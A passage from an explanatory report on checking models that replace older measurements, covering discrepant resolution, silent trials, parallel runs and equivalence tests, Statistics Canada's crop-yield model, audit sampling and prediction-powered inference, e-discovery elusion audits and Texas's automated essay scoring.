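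The remedy is to retest a random sample of the agreements as well. Suppose the better laboratory confirms the culture in all 70 disagreements and in the 90 samples that both methods called contaminated, but 20 of the 4,840 samples that both called clean are in fact contaminated. The model has then caught 90 of 120 contaminated samples, so its sensitivity is 75%, while anyone who checked only the disagreements would report 90%. If the utility retests a random tenth of the 4,840, it should find about two of the 20. Each one found represents ten in the full set, which brings the estimated sensitivity to 75%.

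This takes 644 tests, including the disagreements and shared positives, compared with 5,000 for retesting everything. But the estimate is rough. The 484 retested samples have about a 12% chance of including none of the 20 hidden cases, in which case the utility would again report 90%. When contamination is this rare, the sample of shared negatives has to be large.

Hawkins and colleagues give the general method, which multiplies the number of cases in each of the four combinations of results by the share of retested cases that prove positive, then calculates sensitivity from the totals. In their invented example of 3,000 specimens, a new test caught 90% of the cases that an imperfect reference called positive. Retesting 200 specimens from each combination with a better method raised the new test's estimated sensitivity to 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. Errors in a reference can therefore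 also make a good test look worse. The 800 retests gave the same precision as comparing the new test directly with the better method on about 1,450 specimens.

The method works only if the laboratory doing the retests is reliable. If no acceptable reference exists, the FDA recommends reporting how often the two methods agree, without calling the result sensitivity or specificity.

Laboratories still use discrepant resolution. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* describes retesting specimens for four respiratory viruses only when two tests disagreed, then using the majority of the three results as the comparator. When the first two tests gave the same wrong result, the majority was wrong too. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigates disagreements, but reports the findings separately and leaves the original performance figures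 unchanged.

### How hospitals have run silent trials

Many silent trials in medicine appear not to check the model thoroughly against a reference. In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Nature Health, 2026), Tikhomirov and colleagues searched for work from 2015 to 2025 and included 75 of the 891 articles they found. Nearly all 75 reported technical scores such as AUROC, precision and sensitivity. Far fewer reported verifying the model's outputs against ground truth in the clinic, and those that did varied widely in how thoroughly they checked.

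A study can report a precise score without such a check if it treats existing records as the correct answers, but those records may be poor. Gallifant and colleagues cite evidence that diagnostic codes capture only about 68% of immunotherapy side effects that lead to a hospital stay. If a model were scored against those codes, correctly finding any of the other side effects would count as an error.

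The trials also had different names and purposes, and the review found little discussion of how staff would work with the tools. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) quotes Tikhomirov saying that some trials used measures that "weren't clinically useful". No formal guidelines existed when the review appeared. Project CANAIRI, an international consortium led by Melissa McCradden, is developing them, and McCradden would like silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. The consortium wants the trials to cover more than accuracy, including fairness to local patients and whether a tool fits into staff routines.

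### What a silent run cannot show

Since nobody sees the output, a silent run gives no evidence about how people will respond to it. Staff might ignore a correct warning or stop checking samples that the model leaves unflagged. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent deployment cannot directly establish whether a tool reduces pathologists' workload. Gallifant and colleagues measured the effect on staff in a separate randomised study, where the system cut the median time to review a note from 428 to 242 seconds.

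*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, combined silent and live use of an assistant based on a language model. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the assistant. For the others, it ran in shadow mode, recording the alerts they would have received, so that Penda could compare the two groups on similar cases. Observers who followed clinicians at work also found that slow systems were delaying the assistant's feedback, a problem that testing before deployment had missed.

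Decisions based on a model can also change the data it receives. During the silent run, the utility adds chlorine when a culture comes back positive, about a day after the sample is taken. After the switch, it would add chlorine as soon as the model raises a flag. If chlorine levels are among the model's inputs, those inputs will no longer resemble the ones from the silent run in the hours after a flag.

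Some of a model's accuracy may come from the people it is meant to replace. If technicians take extra samples when they suspect a problem, and the model uses the number of samples as an input, it will do well in the silent run and worse once the technicians are gone. To look for this, evaluators can compare when the model raised alerts with when staff noticed the problem. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends reporting how often a clinical model's first alert came before staff recognised the change in a patient.

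A good result also becomes less informative with time. A five-week run in a dry season provides little evidence of how the model will perform in storms, and no run before the switch could have detected the contaminant that arrived a year later. The four systems in *Validation is not enough* kept the same design, thresholds and intended use for 18 to 24 months, but their behaviour changed, which the study attributes to their operating conditions.

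## Running the old and new methods side by side, and when to stop

A silent run of a few weeks is too short to show how a model performs in a wet spring or a bad harvest, because these happen once a year or less. An organisation can therefore keep running both methods after the model has passed its first tests, and it may publish or act on both results. But it then pays for both, so managers need to know when they can stop.

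### How long the overlap should last

The overlap should cover at least one full cycle of whatever makes the cases vary. For the water utility this is a year, and for a lender it is a business cycle, which can take a decade.

Suppose the utility extends its five-week run to a year, and the model catches 900 of the 1,000 contaminated samples. If the contaminated samples and the misses are both spread evenly over the seasons, each season has 250 contaminated samples, and the 95% interval for the model's sensitivity in that season is about 86% to 93%. If storms account for 40 of the contaminated samples and the model catches 36 of them, the interval for storms is wider, at 77% to 96%. The real uncertainty is larger still, because samples from the same storm are not independent.

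Some conditions may not occur during the overlap. If a severe drought comes in one year out of ten on average, a four-year overlap has a 34% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% would take 29 years. Few organisations will pay for that, so most will have to test the model on old records from unusual years, or keep some reference measurements going indefinitely.

### Showing that the difference is small enough

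It is a mistake to treat "no significant difference" between the two methods as a pass after the overlap, though people often do. A shorter overlap makes this test easier to pass. Suppose a model forecasts a yearly total, and its errors have a standard deviation of 4% around some average bias. Over four years the average error is −3%. The 95% interval for the bias runs from −6.9% to +0.9%, which includes zero, so the difference isn't significant. But a bias of −6% fits these results exactly as well as no bias.

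An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the model. The organisation first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not change anyone's decisions, and the model passes only if the whole interval lies inside it. (Statisticians often use a 90% interval for this. The sums below use the stricter 95%.)

With n independent comparisons, the interval extends 1.96 × 4/√n points either side of the average. To estimate the bias to within 2 points, n must be at least (1.96 × 4/2)² = 15.4, which rounds up to 16 comparisons.

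| Independent comparisons | 95% interval for the average bias |
|---|---|
| 1 | ± 7.8 points |
| 4 | ± 3.9 points |
| 16 | ± 2.0 points |
| 64 | ± 1.0 points |

These figures apply only if the standard deviation is known. If the organisation has to estimate it from the same results, it needs about 18 comparisons instead of 16.

Passing an equivalence test takes even more data. With 16 comparisons and a margin of 2 points, the interval is almost as wide as the margin, so even an unbiased model would pass only if its average error happened to be almost exactly zero. An unbiased model needs about 42 comparisons to have an 80% chance of passing, or about 11 if the margin is 4 points.

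If the forecasts are yearly, each comparison takes a year. Adding more regions or products doesn't help much when the same weather or recession affects them all. The average error can also hide large individual errors, since a model that is 10% too high one year and 10% too low the next has an average error of zero. The organisation therefore needs a separate limit on the size of individual errors.

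The utility should also decide in advance when it will run the test. If it recalculates the interval every month and stops the first time the model passes, the model gets many chances to pass by luck. The utility also needs a plan for an inconclusive result, such as continuing the old method on a smaller random sample.

### Two instrument changes with too little overlap

Climate scientists have had to correct records in which one instrument replaced another without a proper comparison. In the mid-1980s the US National Weather Service began replacing the glass thermometers in wooden shelters at its volunteer weather stations with electronic sensors in small plastic shelters. Few stations ran the old and new instruments side by side.

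*Effects of Recent Thermometer Changes in the Cooperative Station Network* (Quayle and colleagues, 1991) estimated the effect afterwards by comparing 424 stations that had changed with 675 that had not. The new equipment lowered the average daily maximum by about 0.4°C and raised the average daily minimum by about 0.3°C. The average temperature therefore fell by only about 0.1°C, but the range between the day's high and low shrank by 0.7°C, a serious problem for anyone studying that range. An overlap therefore has to compare every quantity that people use, which is another reason to list the uses of the old measurement first.

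The repair was possible because the stations changed equipment at different times and the records showed which equipment each one had. If every station had changed on the same day, nobody could have used unchanged stations to tell the effect of the new equipment from that of the weather. An organisation with many sites can get the same protection by staggering its switch. But an average correction is only approximate for any single station, and running both thermometers there for a year would have given a better one.

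The other case is the Sun's total energy output. Satellite instruments of the 1980s disagreed by a few tenths of a percent about its absolute level, while the output varies by only about 0.1% over the 11-year solar cycle. To build a long record, scientists therefore have to run each new instrument alongside the old one and measure the offset. NASA planned to do this with two instruments, ACRIM1 and ACRIM2, but the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 delayed ACRIM2's launch. ACRIM1 stopped in 1989 and ACRIM2 began measuring in late 1991, so the two never overlapped.

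Two less precise instruments operated through the gap, but they drifted relative to each other. Richard Willson, who led the ACRIM experiments, used one to connect the records and found that the Sun's output had risen by about 0.04% per decade between the solar minima of 1986 and 1996. Claus Fröhlich and Judith Lean corrected that instrument's readings for what they considered a change in its sensitivity, and found no significant rise. The dispute lasted for decades because nobody can go back and take the missing measurements.

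### Bank rules that require an overlap

Bank regulators have made this overlap a legal requirement. A bank must fund itself partly with capital, which absorbs losses, and the minimum depends on how risky its assets are. Regulators provide a standard formula for calculating that minimum. They have also let some large banks use their own risk models, which often produce a lower one.

Under the US rules for these models, a bank must first complete a satisfactory parallel run of at least four consecutive quarters, reporting its capital ratios under both methods. Four quarters cover every season but usually not a recession. The rules took effect in 2008, but regulators did not let the first eight banks leave the parallel run until February 2014. Even then, the banks had to keep doing the standard calculation and meet their requirements under whichever method gave the lower capital ratio. In July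 2023 US regulators proposed to stop using banks' own models for credit risk in these rules, which would leave no such models to run in parallel.

The international Basel standards keep the old calculation running permanently through an output floor. Once the floor is fully phased in, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital it needs, cannot fall below 72.5% of the total under the standard approaches. If the standard approaches give $100 billion and the bank's own models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. At a minimum ratio of 8%, it needs $5.8 billion of capital, compared with $4.8 billion under its own models.

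The European Union began applying the floor in January 2025, on a schedule that sets it at 55% for 2026 and 72.5% from 2030. The UK chose to start in January 2027. Canada had already reached 67.5% when its regulator postponed further increases indefinitely in February 2025.

The floor limits how much harm an error in a bank's model can do, but it doesn't show whether the model is right. The standard formula is itself a rough estimate of risk, so only actual losses can show which calculation was closer. A bank can run both methods permanently because the old one is arithmetic on accounts it already keeps. The water utility couldn't justify a permanent overlap in the same way, because its old method takes 50,000 cultures a year.

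### How Statistics Canada replaced its September crop survey

Statistics Canada used to survey farmers about their crops six times a year. It asked about yield, the amount harvested per acre, in July, September and November. In July and September, farmers could only estimate what they would harvest. By November most had finished harvesting, and the agency used its largest sample, so it treats the November result as the most accurate figure for the year. The November survey is therefore the reference measurement, and the surveys that the model replaced were forecasts.

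*Crop Yield Modelling Using Remote Sensing, Agroclimatic Data and Statistical Survey Data* (Reichert, Bédard and colleagues, 2016) describes the model, which combines satellite readings of how green the fields are, weather data from 416 stations and the yields farmers reported in July. For each farming region, software selected up to five predictors from about 80 candidates and fitted them to past November yields. The agency then combined the regional results, weighting each by the area farmers had reported planting in June.

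The July survey was thus an important input to the model. According to The Western Producer's *Model-based forecasting debuts* (2015), the agency had planned to start using the model in 2014 but delayed it a year because it was not accurate enough. Adding the July answers was one of the changes that improved it. Frédéric Bédard, a senior analyst at the agency, said the new version differed from the November yields by 5% on average.

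In 2015 the agency published the model's estimates and also ran the September survey. The table compares both with that year's November yields for some of the 15 crops.

| Crop, 2015 | Model's error | September survey's error |
|---|---|---|
| Canola | −17.3% | −18.3% |
| Spring wheat | −8.0% | −5.5% |
| Durum wheat | −10.3% | −10.3% |
| Lentils | −17.3% | −10.5% |
| Corn | −4.0% | −8.9% |

The model was closer for seven crops, the survey for another seven, and they tied on durum wheat. Across all 15, the average size of the error was 8.9% for the model and 8.4% for the survey. The model's figure was too low for 13 crops and the survey's for 12. Because so many errors were in the same direction, the 15 crops don't count as 15 independent comparisons.

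One year was not enough to show which method was more accurate, so the agency also compared them over the years since 1987, when its satellite records begin. Neither method was consistently closer to the November results for any crop, but the model's worst errors were larger than the survey's. This comparison is weaker evidence than running both methods live for the same number of years, because the developers built the model using data from those years. The 2015 estimates were a fairer test because the agency published them before the November results existed.

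Reichert and colleagues call the two methods comparable but report no equivalence margin for replacing one with the other. Their rule for deciding which modelled yields to publish is roughly equivalent to allowing a difference of up to 25% from the November figure. That may be reasonable for withholding very poor estimates, but it's far too loose to show that one method can replace another.

The agency cancelled the September survey in 2016, so it no longer had to phone more than 9,000 farmers and could publish its estimates earlier. *The Evolution of the Use of Satellite and Administrative Data* (Nkwimi Tchahou, Mohl and colleagues, 2022) reports a saving of about $150,000. The decision was defensible, given how poorly the September survey had predicted some crops. The agency kept the November survey, so it could still check its estimates.

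### Removing an input to the model

In 2020 Statistics Canada replaced the July survey with modelled estimates too, as its *Field Crop Reporting Series* explains. The agency therefore lost the farmers' answers that had helped make the first model good enough.

Nkwimi Tchahou and colleagues describe a new version of the model, designed to work without the July survey answers. It is trained on crop insurance records, which give the yield of individual parcels of land after each harvest. In the agency's nine years of estimates for Manitoba, the new model's July figures were much closer to the November figures than the July survey's had been, and its September figures were about as good as the September survey's. In Manitoba, then, dropping the July answers does not seem to have made the estimates less accurate on average.

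The effect elsewhere is less clear. By May 2022 the agency was using the new version in Manitoba and Saskatchewan, and the older model in other provinces until it had enough years of insurance data. Nkwimi Tchahou and colleagues do not explain what the older model used in place of the July yields. They report that the modelled estimates were still generally below the November figures, and that the model performed poorly in 2021, during a severe drought on the Prairies.

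The new version has its own weaknesses. About two-thirds of Manitoba's parcels drop out because they contain more than one crop, and the agency has to adjust for this because mixed parcels tend to have lower yields. The agency also assumes that uninsured crops yield as much as insured ones, and it has to keep negotiating with the provincial insurers for their data.

Any organisation planning a switch should check whether the model uses the old measurement as an input. If the water utility's model uses last week's culture results, the utility would have to withhold them during the overlap to see how the model performs without them.

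### The 2025 and 2026 harvests

In September 2025 the model forecast 36.6 million tonnes of wheat and 20.0 million tonnes of canola (Statistics Canada, *Model-based principal field crop estimates, August 2025*, 2025). Many people in the grain industry thought the forecasts were too low. Peter Watts of the Canadian Malting Barley Technical Centre told The Western Producer that the model did not seem to account properly for the widespread rain in late July (*StatCan stands by its model-based crop forecast*).

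John Seay, who heads the agency's crop reporting unit, defended the model in the same article. He said internal research had shown the models to be at least as good as the surveys they replaced. He considered it unfair to compare the forecast with industry estimates from a month later, because the forecast used information only up to August 31. He thought the model had picked up the improvement in the fields during August. Manitoba Co-operator's *Canadian crop production revised mostly higher from August* (2025) partly supports him, since the agency's wheat forecast had risen by about a million tonnes from the previous month's.

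The November survey, which went to about 27,200 farms, found much larger crops than the model had forecast. Statistics Canada's *Production of principal field crops, November 2025* (2025) put wheat at 40.0 million tonnes and canola at 21.8 million, both records. The model's forecasts for both were about 8% too low. The error came almost entirely from yields, the part that the agency models. For spring wheat, the harvested area was almost the same in the forecast and the survey, but the yield was 53.1 bushels per acre in the forecast and 58.8 in the survey.

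The August 31 cut-off partly excuses the error, but not any failure to account for rain that fell in July. Late-season rain did help the crop, and some of the benefit may have appeared only in September. *Record large Canadian wheat and canola crops* (Alberta Farmer Express, 2025) reports that the wheat total exceeded even the highest forecast from trade analysts, who had more recent information.

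It's harder to judge the claim that the model is as good as the old surveys. The November survey measures the model's error each year, but it can't show what a September survey would have found in 2025. The farmers might have been just as wrong, as they were about canola in 2015. To keep comparing the two methods, the agency would have had to repeat a small version of the old survey every few years.

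The 2026 results were different again. BNN Bloomberg's *Canadian wheat production drops, canola output flat, StatCan says* (2026) reported the model's forecasts in September, and Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta wheat production falls 7.3 per cent and canola harvest declines* (2026) reported the survey results on December 4. The 2026 errors for wheat and barley in this table are estimates from the percentage changes in the two reports.

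| Crop | 2025 forecast (million tonnes) | 2025 survey (million tonnes) | Error in 2025 | Error in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 36.6 | 40.0 | −8% | about −3% |
| Canola | 20.0 | 21.8 | −8% | +9% |
| Barley | 8.2 | 9.7 | −15% | about −8% |

For canola, the model forecast 22.1 million tonnes in 2026 and the survey found 20.3 million. The agency made its forecast before two weeks of wet weather that slowed the harvest, so the cut-off may again explain part of the error.

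An analyst who noticed the 8% shortfall in 2025 might have scaled up the next canola forecast to compensate. That would have given about 24.1 million tonnes, almost 19% above the survey, and doubled the error.

In 2025 the model's forecasts were too low in the west, where yields were high, and slightly too high for corn and soybeans, which grow mostly in the drier east. This could happen if the model's predictions stay closer to normal than real harvests do. But the 2026 canola error doesn't fit that explanation, because the survey estimate was above the crop's five-year average and the forecast was even higher.

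The survey figures can change too, because the agency revises them for two years as it learns how much grain farmers have sold and stored. By September 2026 it had raised its estimate of the 2025 canola crop to 22.2 million tonnes, which makes the model's original error about 10%. The 2024 revision was larger, at 7.5%. Farmtario's *AAFC updates canola in July balance sheet* reports an increase from 17.85 million tonnes to almost 19.19 million. So part of the gap between a forecast and the first survey result can be error in the survey.

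Seay said in 2025 that there were no plans to replace the November survey with a model, and that both the government and the industry wanted to keep it. Money is tighter now, and Statistics Canada's *Delivering trusted data through change* describes staff and programme cuts that began in January 2026, as well as plans to discontinue some surveys whose data can come from other sources or methods. The November survey still went out to about 27,200 farms that autumn.

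## Random audits after the switch: how many cases and which

Statistics Canada's November survey measures the whole crop again every year. The water utility can't afford the equivalent, 50,000 cultures, so it has to rely on an audit sample after the switch. The right sample size depends on whether the utility wants to show that misses are rare, notice when they become more common, or estimate the total amount of contamination.

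### Drawing the sample

An audit can support conclusions about unchecked cases only if every case had a known chance of selection. If technicians culture whichever bottles are convenient, they will mostly pick weekday samples from nearby pipes, and a low miss rate among those samples is weak evidence about the rest of the network. If they pick bottles that look suspicious, they will find more contamination per culture, but nobody can tell how much of it is due to how they chose the bottles.

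The audit must include unflagged cases. The utility already cultures the 1,500 samples the model flags, and all 300 samples with the new contaminant were among the other 48,500.

Whoever selects the audit cases should not run the model or report to the person who does. A team judged on the model's accuracy has a reason to leave out awkward cases, and it could give extra attention to samples it knows the laboratory will check. The utility could have its laboratory manager select the bottles each day, after the software has logged the model's output, using a random number generator whose settings others can inspect later. If a selected bottle breaks, she should record it as missing. Replacing it without a record could bias the audit if bottles from certain sites break more often.

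### Showing that misses are rare

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that fewer than 0.5% of unflagged samples are contaminated. If the true miss rate is p, a randomly chosen unflagged sample is clean with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.5%, that probability falls to 5% at

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 = 597.6.

If the utility cultures 598 unflagged samples and finds no contamination, it can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.5%. The rule of three approximates the required sample size by dividing 3 by the miss rate, which here gives 600.

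| Miss rate to rule out | Cultures needed, all of them clean |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A good model can easily fail this test. The utility's model normally has a miss rate of 0.2%, well inside the limit, but the chance of finding no misses in 598 unflagged samples is only 29%. If the utility cultured 947 samples instead, it could allow one miss, which would raise the chance of passing to 42%. As with the equivalence test, the utility has to choose the rule before it starts.

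A miss rate of 0.5% means about 240 contaminated samples are missed each year. A model that caught 900 and missed 240 would have a sensitivity of only 79%.

### Setting an alarm

A model that passes this test can still get worse later, so the utility also needs a rule for reacting to a rise in misses. Say it cultures 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged samples a year. On average these include about 2 contaminated samples in a normal year and about 8 once the new contaminant has arrived. The actual count varies by chance, and for rare events like these the Poisson formula gives the probability of finding exactly k when the average is m:

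P(k) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!

Adding up these probabilities shows how often each possible alarm would sound.

| Alarm sounds at | False alarm in a normal year | Chance of catching the new contaminant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 misses or more | 15% | 96% |
| 5 or more | 6% | 91% |
| 6 or more | 2% | 83% |
| 7 or more | 0.5% | 72% |
| 8 or more | 0.1% | 58% |

An alarm at 6 gives one false alarm in about 50 years and misses the contaminant about one time in six. The right threshold depends on how the utility would respond to an alarm. If it would run a few weeks of extra cultures, a false alarm does little harm compared with 300 undetected contaminated samples a year, and an alarm at 5 or even 4 makes more sense. If it would shut the model down, it might prefer 6. With 2,000 audited samples a year, an alarm at 10 would improve on both error rates, sounding falsely about 1% of the time and catching the contaminant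 about 97% of the time.

The alarm is a poor measure of how many misses there are in total. Eight misses in 1,000 cultures scale up to an estimated 388 among all the unflagged samples, with a 95% interval of about 170 to 760.

### Checking every quarter

The 83% chance of an alarm applies only if the contaminant is present all year and the utility is willing to wait until December for the result. If the contaminant arrives in July, the expected count for the year is only about 5, and the chance of reaching the alarm threshold of 6 drops to 41%.

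If the utility divided the same 1,000 cultures into four batches of 250 and tested each batch separately, the increase in contamination would be hard to detect, because a batch contains on average only 0.5 contaminated samples in normal times and 2 afterwards.

| Audit | False alarm in a normal year | Contaminant caught in its first quarter | Caught within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a year, alarm at 6 | 2% | 0% | 83% |
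| 250 a quarter, alarm at 3 | 6% | 34% | 81% |
| 250 a quarter, alarm at 4 | 0.8% | 15% | 49% |
| 1,000 a quarter, alarm at 6 | 7% | 83% | over 99% |

If the alarm is set at 3, the utility has a one in three chance of finding the problem nine months sooner, but will also have three times as many false alarms. Each quarter of delay leaves about 75 more contaminated samples undetected. To match the yearly audit's 83% chance of detection in every quarter, the utility would need four times as many cultures.

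Another option, which needs no extra cultures, is to keep a running total of the last four quarters and raise an alarm whenever it reaches 6. Once the contaminant arrives, the total has a 16% chance of being at least 6 after one quarter, 41% after two, 66% after three and 83% after four. Because the utility checks the total four times a year, false alarms become more frequent, but the chance of one can't exceed about 8% a year.

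### Correcting the model's average

For its ten-year record of contamination, the utility needs a yearly estimate of the share of all samples that are contaminated. That share is 2.0% before the new contaminant appears. The simplest method is to culture 1,000 samples drawn at random from all 50,000. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is then √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000), or 0.44 percentage points.

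The model's output can make this estimate more precise. The model flags 3.0% of samples. An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen samples will find, on average, 12 false alarms and 2 misses, so the model overcounts by 10 in 1,000, or 1.0 percentage point. Subtracting this from 3.0% gives the correct rate of 2.0%. After the contaminant arrives, the model still flags 3.0%, but the audit finds about 12 false alarms and 8 misses. The correction shrinks to 0.4 percentage points and the estimate rises to 2.6%, which is again correct.

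Statisticians call this the difference estimator. With Ŷ for the model's prediction (1 for a flag, 0 otherwise) and Y for the culture result, it is

average of Ŷ over all N cases + average of (Y − Ŷ) over the n audited cases.

If the audit is random, the estimate is right on average, however bad the model is. Its precision depends on how much the corrections vary from case to case. Here the standard error is √(0.0139/1,000), or 0.37 percentage points.

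The formula has become popular in machine learning since 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference (PPI). Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that it is identical to an estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the predictions by a factor λ that shrinks towards zero when the model is poor. It also matches an older survey method, the generalised regression estimator. In the water example the best λ is about 0.6, because 60% of flags are right and each flag should therefore count as roughly 0.6 of a contaminated sample. Using this λ reduces the standard error to 0.30 points.

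Without λ, the correction can do worse than ignoring the model. For yes-or-no predictions, it does better only if contamination is at least 50 percentage points more common among flagged samples than among unflagged ones. The savings are also limited when a language model grades a system stronger than itself.

*Not in My Backyard* (Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the corrections can be. The researchers compared six language models with human annotators on 1,698 texts about homelessness. On average, the models overstated the share of texts expressing "not in my backyard" opposition by 11.5 percentage points and understated the share making factual claims by 30.5 points. The gap for opposition was 4.0 points for GPT-4.1 and 27.4 for Qwen, so each model needs its own correction. The researchers then used GPT-4.1 to label 48,389 more texts. Subtracting 4.0 points from the share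 it labelled as opposition would be a reasonable first correction, but the human-labelled set took up to 50 texts from each city and source and would need reweighting to match the whole collection.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged cases separately

The utility can do much better by treating flagged and unflagged samples as separate groups, or strata. It already cultures all 1,500 flagged samples, so it knows that exactly 900 of them are contaminated. Culturing 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged samples brings the total to 2,500 cultures.

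| Cultures | Standard error of the yearly estimate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 0.44 points |
| 1,000 at random, with the correction | 0.37 points |
| 1,000 at random, with λ = 0.6 | 0.30 points |
| 2,500 at random | 0.28 points |
| 2,500 at random, with the correction | 0.24 points |
| 2,500 at random, with λ = 0.6 | 0.19 points |
| All 1,500 flagged and 1,000 random unflagged | 0.14 points |

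The last design is the most precise because the utility checks every sample in the group that contains 90% of the contaminated ones. All the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, which makes up 97% of samples. Of these, 0.206% are contaminated, so the standard error is 0.97 × √(0.00206 × 0.99794/1,000). A simple random sample would need about 8,600 cultures to be as precise. The 1,000 unflagged cultures also supply the data for the alarm.

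The utility could divide the unflagged samples further into strata. For a fixed total number of cultures, the standard error is smallest when each stratum's share is proportional to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the stratum's size and p is its miss rate. Suppose 2,500 of the unflagged samples scored just below the model's threshold and contain 60 of the 100 misses. They make up 5% of the unflagged group but should get about 22% of its cultures, which would cut the standard error to 0.11 percentage points.

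An audit of only the borderline cases could miss nearly all the samples affected by the new contaminant, because the model gives most of them scores outside the borderline range. The audit should therefore include other cases too, even though testing borderline ones finds the most errors per culture.

Mozer also warns against using one overall correction to compare groups. Suppose the utility has two districts with 25,000 samples each, and all 300 newly contaminated samples come from the eastern one. Contamination is then 3.2% in the east and 2.0% in the west. The model flags 3.0% in both, and subtracting the overall correction of 0.4 points gives 2.6% for both, which hides the difference. Auditing more samples doesn't help, because the overall correction is accurate and the error comes from applying it to each district. The utility needs a separate correction for each district, and enough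 audited samples in both.

Much of the work in 2026 adapts these methods to particular uses. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) adds survey weights, so that the correction still works when some people were more likely than others to be interviewed. It finds that even predictions that are only modestly accurate for individuals can help, as long as they are cheap and real answers are expensive. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) covers cases where researchers need many such estimates at once. Mozer's recent work derives the best way to divide human scoring between strata in randomised trials.

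### Discarded documents in lawsuits

Lawyers have more experience than most people in auditing what a model leaves out. In US civil cases, each side must hand over documents relevant to the dispute, and there may be millions to search. Software now discards many of them before anyone reads them. Lawyers call the discarded documents the null set. To check the software, they read a random sample of the null set and calculate the share that were relevant after all. They call this miss rate elusion.

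A widely cited model for such audits is the January 2018 order by the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. It requires three random samples: 500 documents identified as relevant, 500 that human reviewers rejected and 2,000 that the software excluded. A lawyer who knows the case reads all 3,000 in one batch without knowing which group each came from. The parties then scale up each result to estimate sensitivity, which lawyers call recall.

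Suppose a review identified 50,000 documents as relevant, people rejected another 50,000 and the software excluded 400,000. If the lawyer finds 450, 10 and 40 relevant documents in the three samples, the estimates are 45,000 relevant documents found, 1,000 wrongly rejected by people and 8,000 wrongly excluded by the software. Estimated recall is 45,000 out of 54,000, or 83%. Under the order, recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but it isn't a pass mark, because the content of the missed documents also matters.

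Some later agreements rely on elusion alone. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes a July 2026 order in *James v. Cerebras*, a case in which the parties planned to use generative AI to sort documents. The order calls for a sample of the discarded documents large enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, which usually means about 2,400 documents. The parties expect elusion of no more than 3%. This is a weak test when relevant documents are rare. At the water utility, a model that never flagged anything would pass with a miss rate of 2%.

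A very low rate of relevant documents among those discarded can still mean that a search missed many, as in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a patent case decided in July 2023. The search used keywords rather than a model, but the audit works the same way. Deal Genius read 2,397 of the 590,706 discarded documents and found 2 relevant ones, or 0.08%. At that rate, the search had missed about 490 relevant documents (95% interval about 60 to 1,800), compared with the 54 it had produced. The other side then suggested one more search term, which turned up 28 more relevant documents.

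The special master, a lawyer the court had appointed to settle such disputes, doubted the audit partly because its sample contained none of those 28. But a sound random sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time. Random samples are useful for estimating how many documents are missing, but they often miss particular ones, so he was right to order a further targeted search.

Courts disagree about how much checking to require and who should do it. In April 2025 a New Jersey judge ordered Express Scripts, which manages drug benefits, to sample from all the documents its software had processed. The company had wanted to leave out those that had been through quality control, but the judge was concerned that this could make the recall figure unreliable (eDiscovery Today, *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court*, 2025). Two months later a California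 court let Uber audit samples of the opposing lawyers' relevance decisions (JD Supra, *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*).

In June 2026, however, the judge in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* refused the plaintiffs' request for elusion estimates from LinkedIn's generative AI review, partly because they had not pointed to a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) welcomes the decision because courts apply the same rule to older review software. Requiring a specific deficiency prevents parties from requesting estimates just to look for faults, but it leaves the requesting side in a difficult position, because an elusion estimate is often the best way to discover whether anything is missing.

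### Machine-scored essays in Texas

Texas has audited its automated essay scoring on a much larger scale. Since December 2023, a scoring engine trained on human scores has been the first to mark written answers in English on the state's school tests, known as STAAR. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), at least 25% of these answers then go to human scorers, and the agency uses their scores to monitor the engine daily. Humans also score unusual answers and those on which the engine has low confidence. If a person scores an answer, the human score counts instead of the engine's.

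Before adoption, the engine had to agree with human scorers as often as they agreed with each other. The agency told The Austin Chronicle (*Making the Grade*) that if the engine's scores differ too much from human scores, it pauses the process, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected answer. The agency put the savings from hiring fewer scorers at about $9.8 million.

A 25% sample of millions of answers is far larger than the agency needs to estimate the engine's accuracy. How the agency chooses the answers matters more, and it doesn't say in its description that it chooses them at random. If the low-confidence answers count towards the 25%, the overall agreement rate will make the engine look less accurate than it is, and the agency would have to analyse those answers separately.

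The figures that have alarmed schools come from a different process, in which districts can ask for a human to rescore a test and pay $50 if the score doesn't change. In 2025 Dallas submitted 5,420 tests and 35% of the scores went up, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Across Texas, scores had changed on 28% of about 21,600 rescored tests by late July.

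Neither percentage is an error rate for the engine. Districts choose tests that they think deserve more points, and the agency never lowers a score on review, so ordinary disagreement between two markers can only raise scores. People had also scored some of the disputed tests the first time. In a July 2025 ruling against districts that had challenged the system, the chief justice said that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed but not which of them was right.

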